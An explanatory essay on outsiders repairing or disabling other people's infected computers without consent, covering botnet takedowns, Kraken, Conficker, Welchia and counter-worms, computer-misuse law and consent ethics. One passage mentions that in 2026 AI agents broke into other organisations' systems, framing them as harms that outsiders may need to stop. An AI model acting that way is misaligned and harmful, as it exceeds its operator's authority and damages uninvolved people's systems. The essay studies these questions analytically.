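# Repairing or disabling other people's computers without their consent, and the lessons for AI agents

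## Why outsiders repair computers they do not own

Police forces, companies, internet providers and private individuals sometimes repair or disable other people's computers. They remove malicious software (malware), fix the weakness that let it in, or stop the machine from doing harm. These actions are called remediation. Remediation is non-consensual when the owner has not agreed to it, and often the owner learns of it only afterwards, if at all.

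An outsider might repair someone else's router because criminals can use an infected one to harm both its owner and other people. Until March 2026, a service named SocksEscort infected routers in homes and small businesses and sold access to them. According to the Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*, the service had offered about 369,000 internet addresses for sale since the summer of 2020, and in February 2026 it listed about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States. Customers' traffic passed through these routers and appeared to come from their owners. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that a criminal with a stolen bank password can choose a connection in the account holder's city, which makes the bank less likely to flag the login. Many owners don't know that anyone else is using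 their connection, and if investigators trace the crime, the owner can look like the culprit.

Such a case involves four parties. The owner is the person or organisation entitled to decide what happens on the computer, here the household. The attacker put the malware there or profits from it. The outside victims have no dealings with the owner. SocksEscort's customers, for example, took $1 million in cryptocurrency from a person in New York and $700,000 from a manufacturer in Pennsylvania. The intervener is whoever steps in. In March 2026 the interveners were American agents, who seized a few dozen domain names under court warrants, and police in Austria, France and the Netherlands, who took down servers.

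The roles are not always clear. In July 2026 the FBI and several companies seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a proxy service whose parent company trades on the Nasdaq. Security firms had connected it to at least two million compromised devices whose owners had given little or no consent, according to *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026). The people and organizations that intervene also vary. *Taking Down Botnets* (Dittrich, 2015) reviews ten operations against criminal networks. Three involved law enforcement, four went through the civil courts, and in the other three private parties relied on technical means and the cooperation of some of the sites involved.

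Some technical terms come up in nearly every case. A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by someone other than their owners, and a command server is a computer that sends it instructions. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer on its own. *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Dittrich, Leder and Werner, 2010) collects press reports that the Conficker worm reached more than 800 computers in Sheffield's hospitals and shut Houston's municipal courts for a day. A patch is a correction to a program that closes a weakness in it. A counter-worm is a worm written to remove another worm or to patch the computers it reaches. A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a server to control it remotely.

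### Why owners leave infected machines running

The owner of an infected computer rarely pays for the harm it does to others. Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware*, describe this as a negative externality, a cost that falls on third parties, like pollution. Owners who don't bear this cost spend too little on preventing it, so there is more malware than there would be if they had to pay for the damage.

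A hijacked device can do far more harm to others than to its owner. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that together held more than three million devices, mostly ones such as video recorders, webcams and routers. The operators rented them out for attacks that flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. According to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, some of the floods measured about 30 terabits per second, and some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars. Split evenly among three million devices, 30 terabits per second is about 10 megabits per second each, roughly the load of two high-definition video streams. The true share was presumably higher, since a single botnet would have had fewer devices. Even so, the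 owner might notice only a slow connection for an evening.

Owners also cannot easily see an infection. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa et al., 2025) describes a free web service in Japan that checked people's home devices for malware. The service checked whether the user's internet address had contacted decoy devices or unused internet addresses in the previous 24 hours. This could show that something in the home was infected, but not which device. It found infections for 171 of 114,747 users. Only 67 of the 171 came back for another check, though all had been worried enough to look for a test in the first place. Of those 67, 59 showed improvement; the outcome for the other 104 is unknown. In a survey of users whose problems were not confirmed as fixed, 30% of those who had not tried to do anything said they did not know how.

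Sometimes no repair exists because manufacturers stop issuing patches for old models. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) warns that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive any. The remedy is then for the owner to buy a new router, which benefits strangers.

Outsiders who want to warn an owner often can't reach them. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues point out in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that no public register connects an internet address to a name, and that there is no established channel for reaching the person behind it. They studied Mirai, malware that infects household devices, and found that 87.61% of the infected devices were on the networks of consumer broadband providers. Those providers know who their customers are, which is one reason so many proposals start with them.

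### The argument from harm to others

One argument for stepping in is that it helps the owner. Among the points in favour of cleaning up other people's computers, Dittrich and colleagues list the many users, such as "granny", who cannot handle an infection themselves and would be glad of help. Denning and Strawser, in *Active Cyber Defense*, add that the owners never agreed to the malware and that arguably any of them would rather have it stopped. This argument relies on a guess about what the owner would say, so it fails if the owner says no.

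The argument from harm to others applies even if the owner objects. A right to run one's own computer as one likes does not include letting it attack strangers, so somebody else may stop the attack. The harm also grows for as long as the machine stays infected, which is a reason not to wait. Denning and Strawser use a test from the ethics of war, under which a state may act against a cyber threat if the unjust harm it prevents exceeds, and is proportionate to, the harm it can foresee to innocent people. They think this test is often easy to pass, because the damage from acting is usually temporary and affects property rather than people's bodies. They make an exception for computers that run life support or power grids. They conclude that the action may be impermissible where nobody can reasonably estimate its effects.

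The argument that victims should be protected is strong, but it justifies less than people sometimes suppose. It justifies stopping the harm, which can require much less than a repair. Disconnecting an infected router stops its attacks even if the malware remains. Patching a vulnerable router that has not yet attacked anyone relies on a prediction that it will. The argument also doesn't establish who should act. The objections that Dittrich and colleagues record are mostly about competence. Clean-ups are never complete, they could find no "good worm" that had been completely good, and uncoordinated action might crash the systems that look after hospital patients. Someone can accept all of these objections and still hold that the victims have a claim to protection.

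### What an outsider can do

An outsider can notify the owner, cut the connection, seize the command server, order the malware to stop, delete it, change settings or install a patch, or disable the device. This list runs roughly from the least intrusive intervention to the most, based on how far the outsider reaches into the owner's machine. Ranking the interventions by inconvenience to the owner would give a slightly different order.

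Notification leaves every decision with the owner, and it can fail completely. In an experiment with a European internet provider, Çetin and colleagues found that emails to customers with infected devices had no observable effect, and only half of the recipients they interviewed remembered getting one. The American operation against the Coreflood botnet in 2011 had a better result. The FBI passed the addresses of infected machines to internet providers, which alerted their subscribers and gave them repair tools. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, reports that the number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000, and interprets the remaining infections as showing the limit of voluntary measures. The decline cannot be attributed to the notices alone, though, because the same operation also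 used a stronger method on the machines themselves.

An internet provider can go further and disconnect the customer, or put them in a walled garden, a restricted connection that lasts until the infection is gone. In trials, walled gardens have worked much better than email. Neither step changes anything on the computer, but the household loses most of its internet access, which it will feel more than several steps that rank as more intrusive.

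By contrast, people at home may not notice when someone seizes the command server. The intervener acts on equipment or domain names that the attacker controls, as in the March 2026 operations. The infected devices lose their source of instructions, but the malware remains on them.

The stronger method in the Coreflood case was to order the malware to stop. With a court's permission, a non-profit organisation, the Internet Systems Consortium, replaced the botnet's command servers with its own, which sent a stop command whenever an infected computer called in for instructions. The malware started again each time the owner rebooted, called in, and received the same command. Denning and Strawser note that the government chose not to remove the code, partly for fear of side effects that might damage the computers. They still class the stop command as "noncooperative", their term for any action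 that affects a network without its owner's knowledge and consent. *Beyond the Range of the Moment* (Dittrich and Carpenter, 2015) likewise puts disabling malware at the top of a five-level scale of responses to attack, the level for acting outside one's own authority without the cooperation of owners or operators. That level covers everything from gathering intelligence to retaliation, so it does little to distinguish a stop command from a deletion.

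Deleting malware changes what is stored on the machine. In November 2026, American authorities announced that they had removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers. They blamed it for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, on at least 44 victims in the United States (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*).

A successful deletion removes only what the attacker added, but changing settings or installing a patch affects things the owner may have chosen or may depend on. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI sent commands to routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. The commands collected evidence, restored the settings that determine where a router looks up internet addresses, and blocked the intruders' way back in. Brett Leatherman of the FBI's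 Cyber Division defended the operation by saying that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough". The FBI had tested the commands on the affected models beforehand, and owners can undo the changes with a factory reset.

Disabling the device stops the harm, but it also stops the owner from using the device. Denning and Strawser think it might be permissible for a defender to shut down an innocent person's computer that an attacker is working through, because the shutdown would be short and the defender could compensate the owner. Neither reason applies when someone anonymously and permanently disables a stranger's webcam.

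### The basic rule of computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse laws forbid unauthorised access to a computer even when the motive is good. In the United States the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Several of its offences involve access "without authorization", and another covers people who damage a computer by sending it code or commands. A volunteer who enters a stranger's router to delete malware has no more authorisation than the attacker had. The Justice Department has advised even victims of an attack against trying to "access, damage, or impair" a system that seems to be involved, because doing so is probably illegal.

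British law is at least as strict. The Computer Misuse Act of 1990 prohibits all unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive", in the words of NCC Group, a security company that campaigns to change it. The campaign has made some progress. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a review of whether people doing legitimate research need a legal defence (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026), and the government has since included reform of the Act in its National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. The campaigners want protection for work such as studying weaknesses and tracking threats, which is very different from deleting files on a stranger's computer.

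A good motive may persuade a prosecutor not to pursue a case, but the access is lawful only if the outsider has the owner's consent or some legal authority that takes its place.

### Who may act

People who accept the argument from harm to others still disagree about who may act on it. The views range from the strictest, that only the owner may change the machine, to the loosest, that anyone able to repair it may do so. Some people would have network operators disconnect the machine without touching its contents. Others would let the state change it remotely with a court's permission, as the FBI has done in a series of operations since 2021, or let private companies act under a government licence.

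All five were first developed in response to infected computers. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task. Many agents also depend on a model provider, the company that runs the underlying model and can refuse access to it. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. An outsider who wants to stop such an agent is in much the same position as one who finds an infected router. Strangers are being harmed, the operator may not know about it, and the agent is running on computers and accounts that the outsider has no right to interfere with. How far the older argument applies to agents depends on how closely they resemble infected computers and on who can switch them off.

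## Only the owner may change the machine

The strictest view is that nobody may alter a computer without the owner's consent, even to remove malware. In *Benevolent Worms*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) thinks it is good to patch other people's machines without annoying them, but wrong to do it without their consent. He was objecting to counter-worms. *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* (Seltzer, 2008) names Welchia, which exploited a flaw in Windows in order to patch it, as the best-known example. Schneier understood why a programmer might prefer releasing a worm to negotiating and pleading with people to install patches, but he objected to worms precisely because they bypass that persuasion.

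Property rights are one reason to require consent. Another is that the owner usually knows more about the machine. An outsider sees an internet address and signs of an infection, while the owner knows, or can find out, what the machine is for, which old program will break if something changes, and when it can safely be offline. The owner also bears the consequences of any change. This argument is more convincing for a hospital or a factory than for a household whose members have never opened their router's settings page.

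A consent rule also makes intruders easier to recognise, because anyone who changes the machine without permission is an intruder. If well-meaning strangers were allowed to make changes too, an owner who found an unexplained change would have to work out who made it and why. Dittrich and colleagues concede that researchers working inside a botnet are sometimes indistinguishable from the criminals who control it.

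### Bontchev's twelve objections

In his 1994 paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Vesselin Bontchev, then at the University of Hamburg, collected the arguments against viruses that do something useful. He had asked members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked the idea, and he sorted their answers into six technical, four ethical or legal, and two psychological objections.

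Several of them apply only to programs that spread. The author of a virus can't control where it goes, so it may reach systems nobody has tested it on, including some that did not exist when the author wrote it. An author who later finds a bug has almost no way to recall the copies. Copying also uses up memory and processor time. The Internet Worm of 1988 was not designed to destroy anything, yet its copies used so many resources that they practically brought down a large part of the internet. An ordinary program could do any useful job a virus does, without these risks. An agency that sends one command to a fixed list of routers avoids most of these problems.

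Other objections apply to any repair without consent. Even when it does good, modifying someone else's data without permission is illegal in many countries, and most people consider it unethical. Security tools that detect unexpected changes will raise an alarm, and Bontchev says that a false alarm takes up as much of the owner's time as a real infection. A repair can also interfere with other programs or leave the owner without technical support. Bontchev's centre once helped a lawyer with poor eyesight who relied on software that enlarged text. A fairly harmless virus had infected his computer, and the software's maker refused to help until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the program from clean originals. A company could also refuse to support a computer that a stranger had patched.

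Asking for permission at the machine doesn't always help. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer on which a "beneficial" virus stops a program and waits for someone to approve the change. If the program was about to do something urgent and nobody is at the keyboard, the delay could kill a patient.

The antivirus company ESET has since proposed that governments and police check any plan to deploy malicious code against a list of objections to good viruses.

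Bontchev accepted self-spreading programs that the owner had invited, provided that the default was to stay out. His most successful example was a company network that offers each office computer the latest antivirus software when it logs in. The user may refuse, but then the computer can't use the network, and Bontchev thought the network's owner had every right to set this condition. Automatic updating has since become normal, as WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) points out. An owner who turns it on agrees once, and the manufacturer can then repair the machine many times. This is a good answer to the complaint that owners never get round to patching, as long as the manufacturer still issues patches and malware has not switched the updates off.

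### The Kraken decision

In 2008 Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini, researchers at the security company TippingPoint, found a way to take control of computers in Kraken, a botnet of about 400,000 machines that sent spam. Over seven days, a server they ran received more than 1.8 million requests from infected machines, most of them on home broadband. Pierce told eWeek that "one more click of a button" would have cut those machines off from the criminals running the botnet, but TippingPoint left them as they were.

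The two researchers disagreed with that decision. Amini argued that cleaning could slow the spread of botnets, and Pierce compared an infected computer to a wild driver who puts everyone else on the street at risk. David Endler, the company's director of security research, opposed cleaning the machines because of legal liability and because "you really don't know what you're modifying". He said one of them might be running somebody's life support, and that seeing a burglar break a window doesn't entitle you to break another one and go in after him. Pierce replied that you don't watch a mugging and walk away.

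In Endler's comparison, the owner of the house is the only victim, and an owner can reasonably decide who comes in. Pierce's comparisons involve danger to someone else. A botnet harms both the owners of the infected computers and other people, so neither comparison settles the matter.

The life-support worry depends on how likely a machine is to do something critical and how likely the command is to disrupt it. Any one home computer may be very unlikely to do something critical, but the command would have gone to a great many of them. If one machine in 100,000 were critical, Kraken would have contained about four. An intervener can make disruption less likely by testing the command, as the FBI did in Operation Masquerade, but testing does not reveal what a particular household or clinic uses its computer for. Endler gave no estimate of either probability, and it is hard to see where he could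 have found one.

### Weighing the choice case by case

A 2010 case study by Dittrich, Leder and Werner includes a similar dilemma. Students and staff at the University of Bonn, where Leder and Werner worked, had learned how to take over the Storm botnet, and in December 2008 they presented a way to disinfect its machines. Dittrich and colleagues accept that the technique worked, but are concerned that the team had not fully explored the risks and benefits, had not yet tested the disinfection program on every version of Windows, and had published non-working source code that someone else could complete and use.

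They ask who has a stake in the action, and whether each of those people would feel grateful, neutral or resentful. They class both the owners of infected machines and the general public as primary stakeholders, because the public depends on infected organisations for emergency calls, health care and banking. Including the public is a problem for the view that only the owner's wishes matter.

Dittrich and colleagues compare cleaning strangers' computers with medical research, which has strict rules on consent, and find arguments on both sides. Unknown side effects on a stranger's computer are a little like those of infecting a human subject with a new virus, but the harm is mostly financial. Antivirus programs have also crashed computers, and they still do mostly good. The researchers add that a rule allowing only risk-free actions would end meaningful research. They deliberately don't say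 whether the computers should be cleaned.

Other researchers have done the same kind of weighing and decided to act. The Honeynet Project's *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2012) explains that the group, whose chief ethics and legal officer was Dittrich, went ahead with taking down the Kelihos botnet after considering the risks and benefits. It adds that the decision might be different for other botnets. Zeus, for instance, might require legal action.

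### Telling owners and waiting

People who think a repair requires the owner's consent can still warn the owner. In 2014 a team of researchers tested how well such warnings work, after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers extract secret encryption keys from servers. On April 24, two and a half weeks after the disclosure, the team found 588,686 vulnerable machines. It left out the 56% that were embedded devices, because many of their administrators probably had no way to install a patch. After further exclusions, it had 4,648 contact addresses for the operators of about 213,000 machines.

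The researchers randomly divided the contacts into two groups and emailed one on April 28 and the other on May 7. Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 10.8% of those not yet emailed. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The researchers admitted, in the abstract for a talk at a congress of the CCC, a German hackers' association, that they had assumed mass notices would be too difficult or ineffective.

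The notices clearly made operators act sooner. It is less clear whether they led anyone to patch who otherwise never would have, because the second group was then emailed too, which left no group without a notice for comparison. The second group caught up, and both levelled off with around 57% of operators having begun to patch. That measure was generous, since it counted any operator that had patched at least one machine on the list.

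More than three quarters of the contacts in the first group never replied, but 59% of those who didn't reply had done some patching within three weeks. An outsider therefore can't assume that silence means refusal or neglect. Of the 59 people who replied, 54 were positive and two questioned whether the scan was legal.

Heartbleed also shows why an outsider's repair might have been incomplete. Attackers could already have copied a server's keys, so after patching it the owner needed to create new keys and replace the certificate that proves the site's identity. Among popular websites, 73% of the vulnerable machines had a patch within a month, but only about 10% of the vulnerable sites had new certificates. A stranger could conceivably have installed the patch, but replacing the certificate properly would have needed the owner.

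*You've Got Vulnerability*, a 2016 paper by Li, Durumeric and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with less encouraging results. The researchers notified thousands of organisations about security problems on their networks, and varied the notices to compare their effects. Writing directly to the network's registered contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best. The effect was statistically significant, but most contacts still did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only part of the problem. Reminders produced no further patching. Li and colleagues call the results "promising but ultimately modest". The contacts were mostly people whose job includes looking after a network. Home users may respond even less, as the emails about Mirai suggest.

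### Conficker after six years

Conficker shows what can happen when the waiting goes on for years. The worm appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Each day, infected machines tried to contact a changing list of internet domains for instructions. Companies, researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block those domains before the worm's author could use them. They did this without changing anyone's computer, and it mostly worked. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that nearly everyone interviewed considered the effort a success.

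The group thought its biggest failure was in cleaning up the machines. The Rendon Group's account mentions no formal decision against doing this remotely. Members who worked on clean-up discussed unconventional ways of getting the patch to people, but they lacked both the authority and the resources to carry them out. Rodney Joffe, one of the group's leaders, wrote in a Canadian newspaper that a legal ban on running programs on a computer without the owner's permission had stopped scientists and governments from releasing the equivalent of vaccines.

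Conficker still infected about six million machines in August 2010, according to The Register's *Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (2010). Many of their owners may well have agreed to automatic updates, but the worm disabled those updates, so Microsoft's removal tool was ineffective. Some companies seemed to get rid of the worm but showed up as infected again days or weeks later, probably because they had restored infected backups. Restoring such backups would have undone a remote clean-up too.

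*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the infections in 62 countries until September 2014. Six years after the patch, nearly a million machines were still infected. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, so it took about a year and a half to halve. Several countries had set up national centres to pass warnings to internet providers and help customers clean their computers, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions that the worm could infect, so the owners of infected machines seem to have been slower than average to upgrade.

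Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers had ignored repeated notices, and that others had been reinfected soon after cleaning their machines. Both providers had done fairly well at limiting the worm at its peak, which the researchers take as a sign that the providers' efforts helped.

This is weaker evidence about an active threat, because the working group had cut the machines off from the worm's author and providers may have decided that cleaning them was not worth the trouble. Asghari and colleagues think that would have been a mistake. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6%. A machine that nobody has cleaned is likely to have other weaknesses.

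### The people who never consented to waiting

Leaving an infected machine alone because its owner hasn't agreed to a clean-up can also harm the owner, who hasn't agreed to the malware either. In March 2009 the working group missed a few domains, and the malware's author used them to upgrade some of the infected machines. In April those machines began showing their owners offers for a fake antivirus program at $50 to $100.

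People who depend on a machine they don't own have an even stronger complaint. The patients in Sheffield's hospitals had no say in whether the computers there were patched. Conficker also reached medical equipment in American hospitals. Endler was right that an outsider can't tell whether a machine keeps somebody alive, but if it does, leaving malware on it is dangerous too.

A defender of consent can reply that the attacker is to blame for what the malware does, while the person who sends a faulty repair is to blame for what the repair does. This distinction is morally serious and matters a great deal to a company's lawyers, but it doesn't protect the patient.

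The consent rule is easiest to defend when someone can stop the harm without touching the machine, as the working group did by blocking domains. Even that took daily work, and some national registries eventually said they would stop blocking domains for the upgraded version. If an attack can't be stopped from outside the machine, following the rule means letting it continue until the owner acts, and some owners never read the email warning them about it.

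## Anyone able to repair the machine may do so

The most permissive view is that anyone who knows how to repair a dangerous computer may do so without asking its owner, the police or a court. People who have acted on this view have usually stayed anonymous, because such repairs are a crime in most countries. The writers who come closest to defending the view attach conditions that an anonymous repairer would struggle to meet.

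### Cohen's benevolent viruses

Fred Cohen thought of the computer virus in a class at the University of Southern California in 1983, and his professor, Leonard Adleman, suggested the name. Cohen spent years working on defences against viruses, but he also believed some could be useful, and argued this in a 1991 paper, *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*. One of his examples was a maintenance virus. Zandi explains in *Computer Virus* (2014) that it would do chores that system administrators otherwise do by hand, such as deleting old files and checking for errors.

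In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen argued that whether a virus is good or bad depends on what people use it for, and that a maintenance virus is like any other program except that it distributes itself. He thought it unethical to deny that benevolent viruses exist when researchers had published examples. He also said colleagues had tried to keep him from getting research grants because of these opinions.

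Bontchev writes that the maintenance virus ran only on machines where it found a particular file, which an administrator who wanted the service had to create. Removing the file would shut the program down. Each copy also recorded how much work it did, and the program killed copies that did too little, which was supposed to limit their number. Bontchev still objected that the program never verified where the file came from, and that an ordinary scheduled program could do the same tasks. In *The Case for Beneficial Computer Viruses and Worms*, Moorer reports Cohen's reply that the viruses in his experiments had used few resources and saved a great deal of human effort.

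In Cohen's example, a self-copying program saves labour on a network whose administrator has agreed to it. The example shows that such a program need not be harmful, but it doesn't show that anyone may enter a stranger's computer.

Moorer, an undergraduate at Mississippi State University, went further and suggested that researchers who experiment with viruses should keep an "anti-virus virus" ready in case one escapes. They would have to release it quickly, from a machine free of the original virus. It would spread to other people's machines without their consent and delete itself once it had had time to finish the job.

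### Self-defence and necessity

An uninvited repair needs a different justification, and the obvious candidates are the principles that sometimes let people use force without permission. Himma (2004), in *The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons*, states two of them. The Defense Principle allows a person to use proportional force to protect herself or other innocent people from an attack. The Necessity Principle allows her to infringe an innocent person's rights when necessary to achieve a significantly greater good. Someone repairing an infected home computer will probably have to rely on the Necessity Principle, because the computer is attacking people but its owner is not.

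The philosopher Himma concluded that neither principle ordinarily permits private parties who are attacked to trace the attack back through the computers of innocent people. In *Targeting the innocent* (2004), he gives a reason for rejecting necessity that also applies to repairs. Anyone who acts on a principle needs adequate reason to believe that the situation meets its conditions. The victim usually can't predict the direct and indirect effects of an aggressive response, so she can't know that the good it does will significantly outweigh the harm to innocent people.

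This objection depends on the victim's ignorance, and Himma makes an exception for special knowledge. An expert who had tested a repair on one model of router, and who sent it only to routers of that model, could fairly answer him. A worm's author could not, because the worm spreads to any machine it can enter.

Patrick Lin, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to private action. In *Should Washington Allow Companies to Strike Back Against Hackers?*, where he and Roff take opposite sides, Lin argues that companies are losing a lot of money to attacks the government seems powerless to stop, so they may be morally justified in counterattacking even if it is technically illegal. Because this argument rests on the state's failure to protect companies, it weakens as the state's protection improves. Lin is also discussing counterattacks on the attacker's computers, whereas a repairer usually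 works on a bystander's.

Lin's *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016) examines six arguments, including one from public health, and gives the case on both sides. According to Stanford CIS's *Hitting back at hackers*, Lin has said that there is a moral case for hacking back but that the case for its legality and effectiveness is under-developed. He also accepts that innocent people could get hurt. Computerwoche reports that he would let the courts deal with anyone who hits the wrong target or acts unreasonably. Courts can do that only if they can find the person responsible, which an anonymous repairer tries to prevent.

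Some people think negligent owners have less right to object. *It is Time for Some 'Friendly' Worms*, an opinion piece published by Internet News after the Blaster worm of 2003, suggested that home users who ignore a patch for months should perhaps give up some privacy and accept automatic patches, so that their machines don't attack others. Blaster was a poor example of such neglect, because Microsoft had released the patch less than four weeks before the worm appeared.

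*The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, leaves open how much negligence matters and what a defender may do when the hijacked computer belongs to a hospital, an airport or an emergency call centre. The ordinary law of self-defence grew out of cases such as stopping a bicycle thief, where a mistake hurts few people, whereas a mistake in a counter-worm could cause massive damage to many.

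### Welchia

Blaster began to spread on August 11, 2003, through a weakness in Windows, and within a week Symantec had counted more than 572,000 infections. On Bugtraq, a security mailing list, administrators complained about people who never patched their systems, and someone asked whether the worm could be modified to patch machines instead. One of the first replies warned that this would upset a lot of people and break several laws. Bransfield, who helped a government organisation deal with the Welchia worm that followed, thinks the question may have given somebody the idea for it (*The Welchia Worm*, 2003).

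Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared on August 18. *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* (Naraine, 2003) reports that the worm deleted Blaster from the machines it entered, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer so the patch would take effect. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

People disagree about the motive of the worm's author, though the effects on owners and networks were the same either way. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) called the worm an apparently misguided attempt to do good. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) points out that it also opened a backdoor, a hidden way for someone to get in later. The two worm researchers think the worm's author patched machines to avoid infecting them twice, and removed Blaster because it was a competitor that made them unstable. Their explanation is hard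 to reconcile with the removal date, since a criminal who wanted to keep the machines would hardly have given them up after four and a half months.

The worst of these was congestion. Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that it flooded local networks with traffic. Bransfield writes that the traffic brought networks "to their knees all over the country". Weaver and Ellis blame a fault in its search code, and say Welchia disrupted networks far more than Blaster had. Welchia also disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

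The patching also went badly. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave a computer vulnerable and cause problems when its owner tried to install the real one. Welchia got into computers through two weaknesses but tried to patch only one. Even a correct installation would soon have been out of date, because Microsoft replaced that patch with a newer one. An owner who found signs of the old patch would have been wrong to assume that the machine was safe.

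The worm created new problems on the machines it was supposedly fixing. Bekker reported that it made some Windows 2000 computers unstable by crashing a service, and weakened security on every machine it infected by installing a file-transfer server.

Van Dussen (2004), a network operator who had tracked the Welchia worm since August 2003, estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* on January 20 that people had removed it from only about 20 to 30% of the infected machines. He thought the rest had rebooted after January 1 and the worm had then removed itself. Network traffic finally returned to normal.

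This was one operator's estimate, and he didn't explain how he reached it. If it is roughly right, the removal date did far more to end the outbreak than all the people who tried to clean their machines. That supports building in an expiry date, and it is a reason to worry about any counter-worm without one, because most owners evidently left Welchia running for months. The estimate doesn't cover how many machines Welchia had protected from Blaster, which was still infecting computers in August 2004.

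### Counter-worms and ordinary patching

Weaver and Ellis compared counter-worms, which they call white worms, with patch management, in which each computer on a network runs a small program that installs the updates its administrator sends. Patch management updates every machine that has the program and no others, and its behaviour is easier to test than a worm's. It can also work faster because it doesn't have to search for machines.

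Speed matters most when a harmful worm is already spreading. In the researchers' simulations, a counter-worm released very early in an outbreak typically protected less than 3% of the vulnerable machines. Even one released at the same moment as the harmful worm could be expected to save only half. The attacker could also use any trick that made the counter-worm faster. Releasing a counter-worm in time would mean reacting almost immediately to an alarm, but the best detection systems of the period raised slightly more than one false alarm a day.

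A counter-worm released after an outbreak may have no way into the infected machines, because attackers commonly close the weakness they came in through to keep rivals out. Weaver and Ellis admit that patch management doesn't reliably help with these machines either, because malware often disables the software that protects them.

An article that Schneier quotes and criticises describes a more encouraging simulation, in which decoy computers detect a virus and set off an automatic immune response. The virus infected 5% of a network of 50,000 computers, but only 0.001% of a network of 200 million. These figures depend on the fix working properly, which Welchia's often didn't.

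Patch management is an alternative only where somebody has installed it. Weaver and Ellis describe it as purely consensual and recommend it for controlled networks, such as a company's. The argument for uninvited repair is most tempting for neglected home routers, which usually have no administrator. Whether a counter-worm would be better than leaving such a router infected therefore depends more on the worm's own risks than on how it compares with patch management.

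### Which faults a better programmer could avoid

A more careful programmer could have avoided much of the damage Welchia did by making the worm search more slowly, install the patch correctly and leave no backdoor. On their own, these faults show only that Welchia was a badly executed counter-worm.

They were also fairly predictable. A counter-worm released months after the original worm misses most of the outbreak, so its author has to work quickly and has little time for testing. Welchia appeared only a week after Blaster. Weaver and Ellis say it is hard to make a worm do exactly what its author wants even with a lot of testing, let alone while responding to another worm.

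Even good programming would leave other faults, including the lack of control that Bontchev objected to. An author may program a worm to stay inside one organisation's network, but Weaver and Ellis point out that an infected laptop can move to another network, where the same addresses belong to somebody else's critical machines. An addressing mistake in a worm can spread, whereas one in a program that only scans for weaknesses affects just the machines at the wrong address.

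John Shoch and Jon Hupp lost control of a worm even in their own laboratory, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They had written worms that used idle computers for tasks such as running diagnostics and sharing out the computation for animations. They left one running overnight, and by morning it had crashed several machines, some of which they couldn't physically reach. When they restarted a machine, the worm soon spread to it and crashed it again. Moorer notes that they had luckily included a network signal that could shut the worm down.

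Good software distribution also conflicts with rapid spread, and a worm's author can't fix this with better code. Owners should be able to refuse a program, choose how to install it, and remove it later. Schneier argues that each of these options makes it harder for a worm to spread, and that the features that help it spread make it worse for owners.

Someone who releases a counter-worm also can't know what else is happening on the machines it reaches. If a patch requires a restart and the infection wasn't making the computer unstable, restarting a critical system may do more damage than leaving the infection there. Official approval in one country doesn't remove the legal problem, because a counter-worm that crosses a border is subject to the law of the country it enters. Weaver and Ellis warn that a government could even treat serious damage as an act of war.

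Sending the repair only to a fixed list of machines would avoid the problems caused by copying, but not those caused by acting without consent.

### From Code Green to BrickerBot

Code Green, a worm written in 2001 to counter the Code Red worm, may have done little in practice. Bransfield lists it among the "good worms" that caused trouble, but Weaver and Ellis cite it as a worm that somebody wrote, and Welchia and Anti-Santy as worms that somebody released. If Code Green never spread widely, it did owners little harm and protected few of them.

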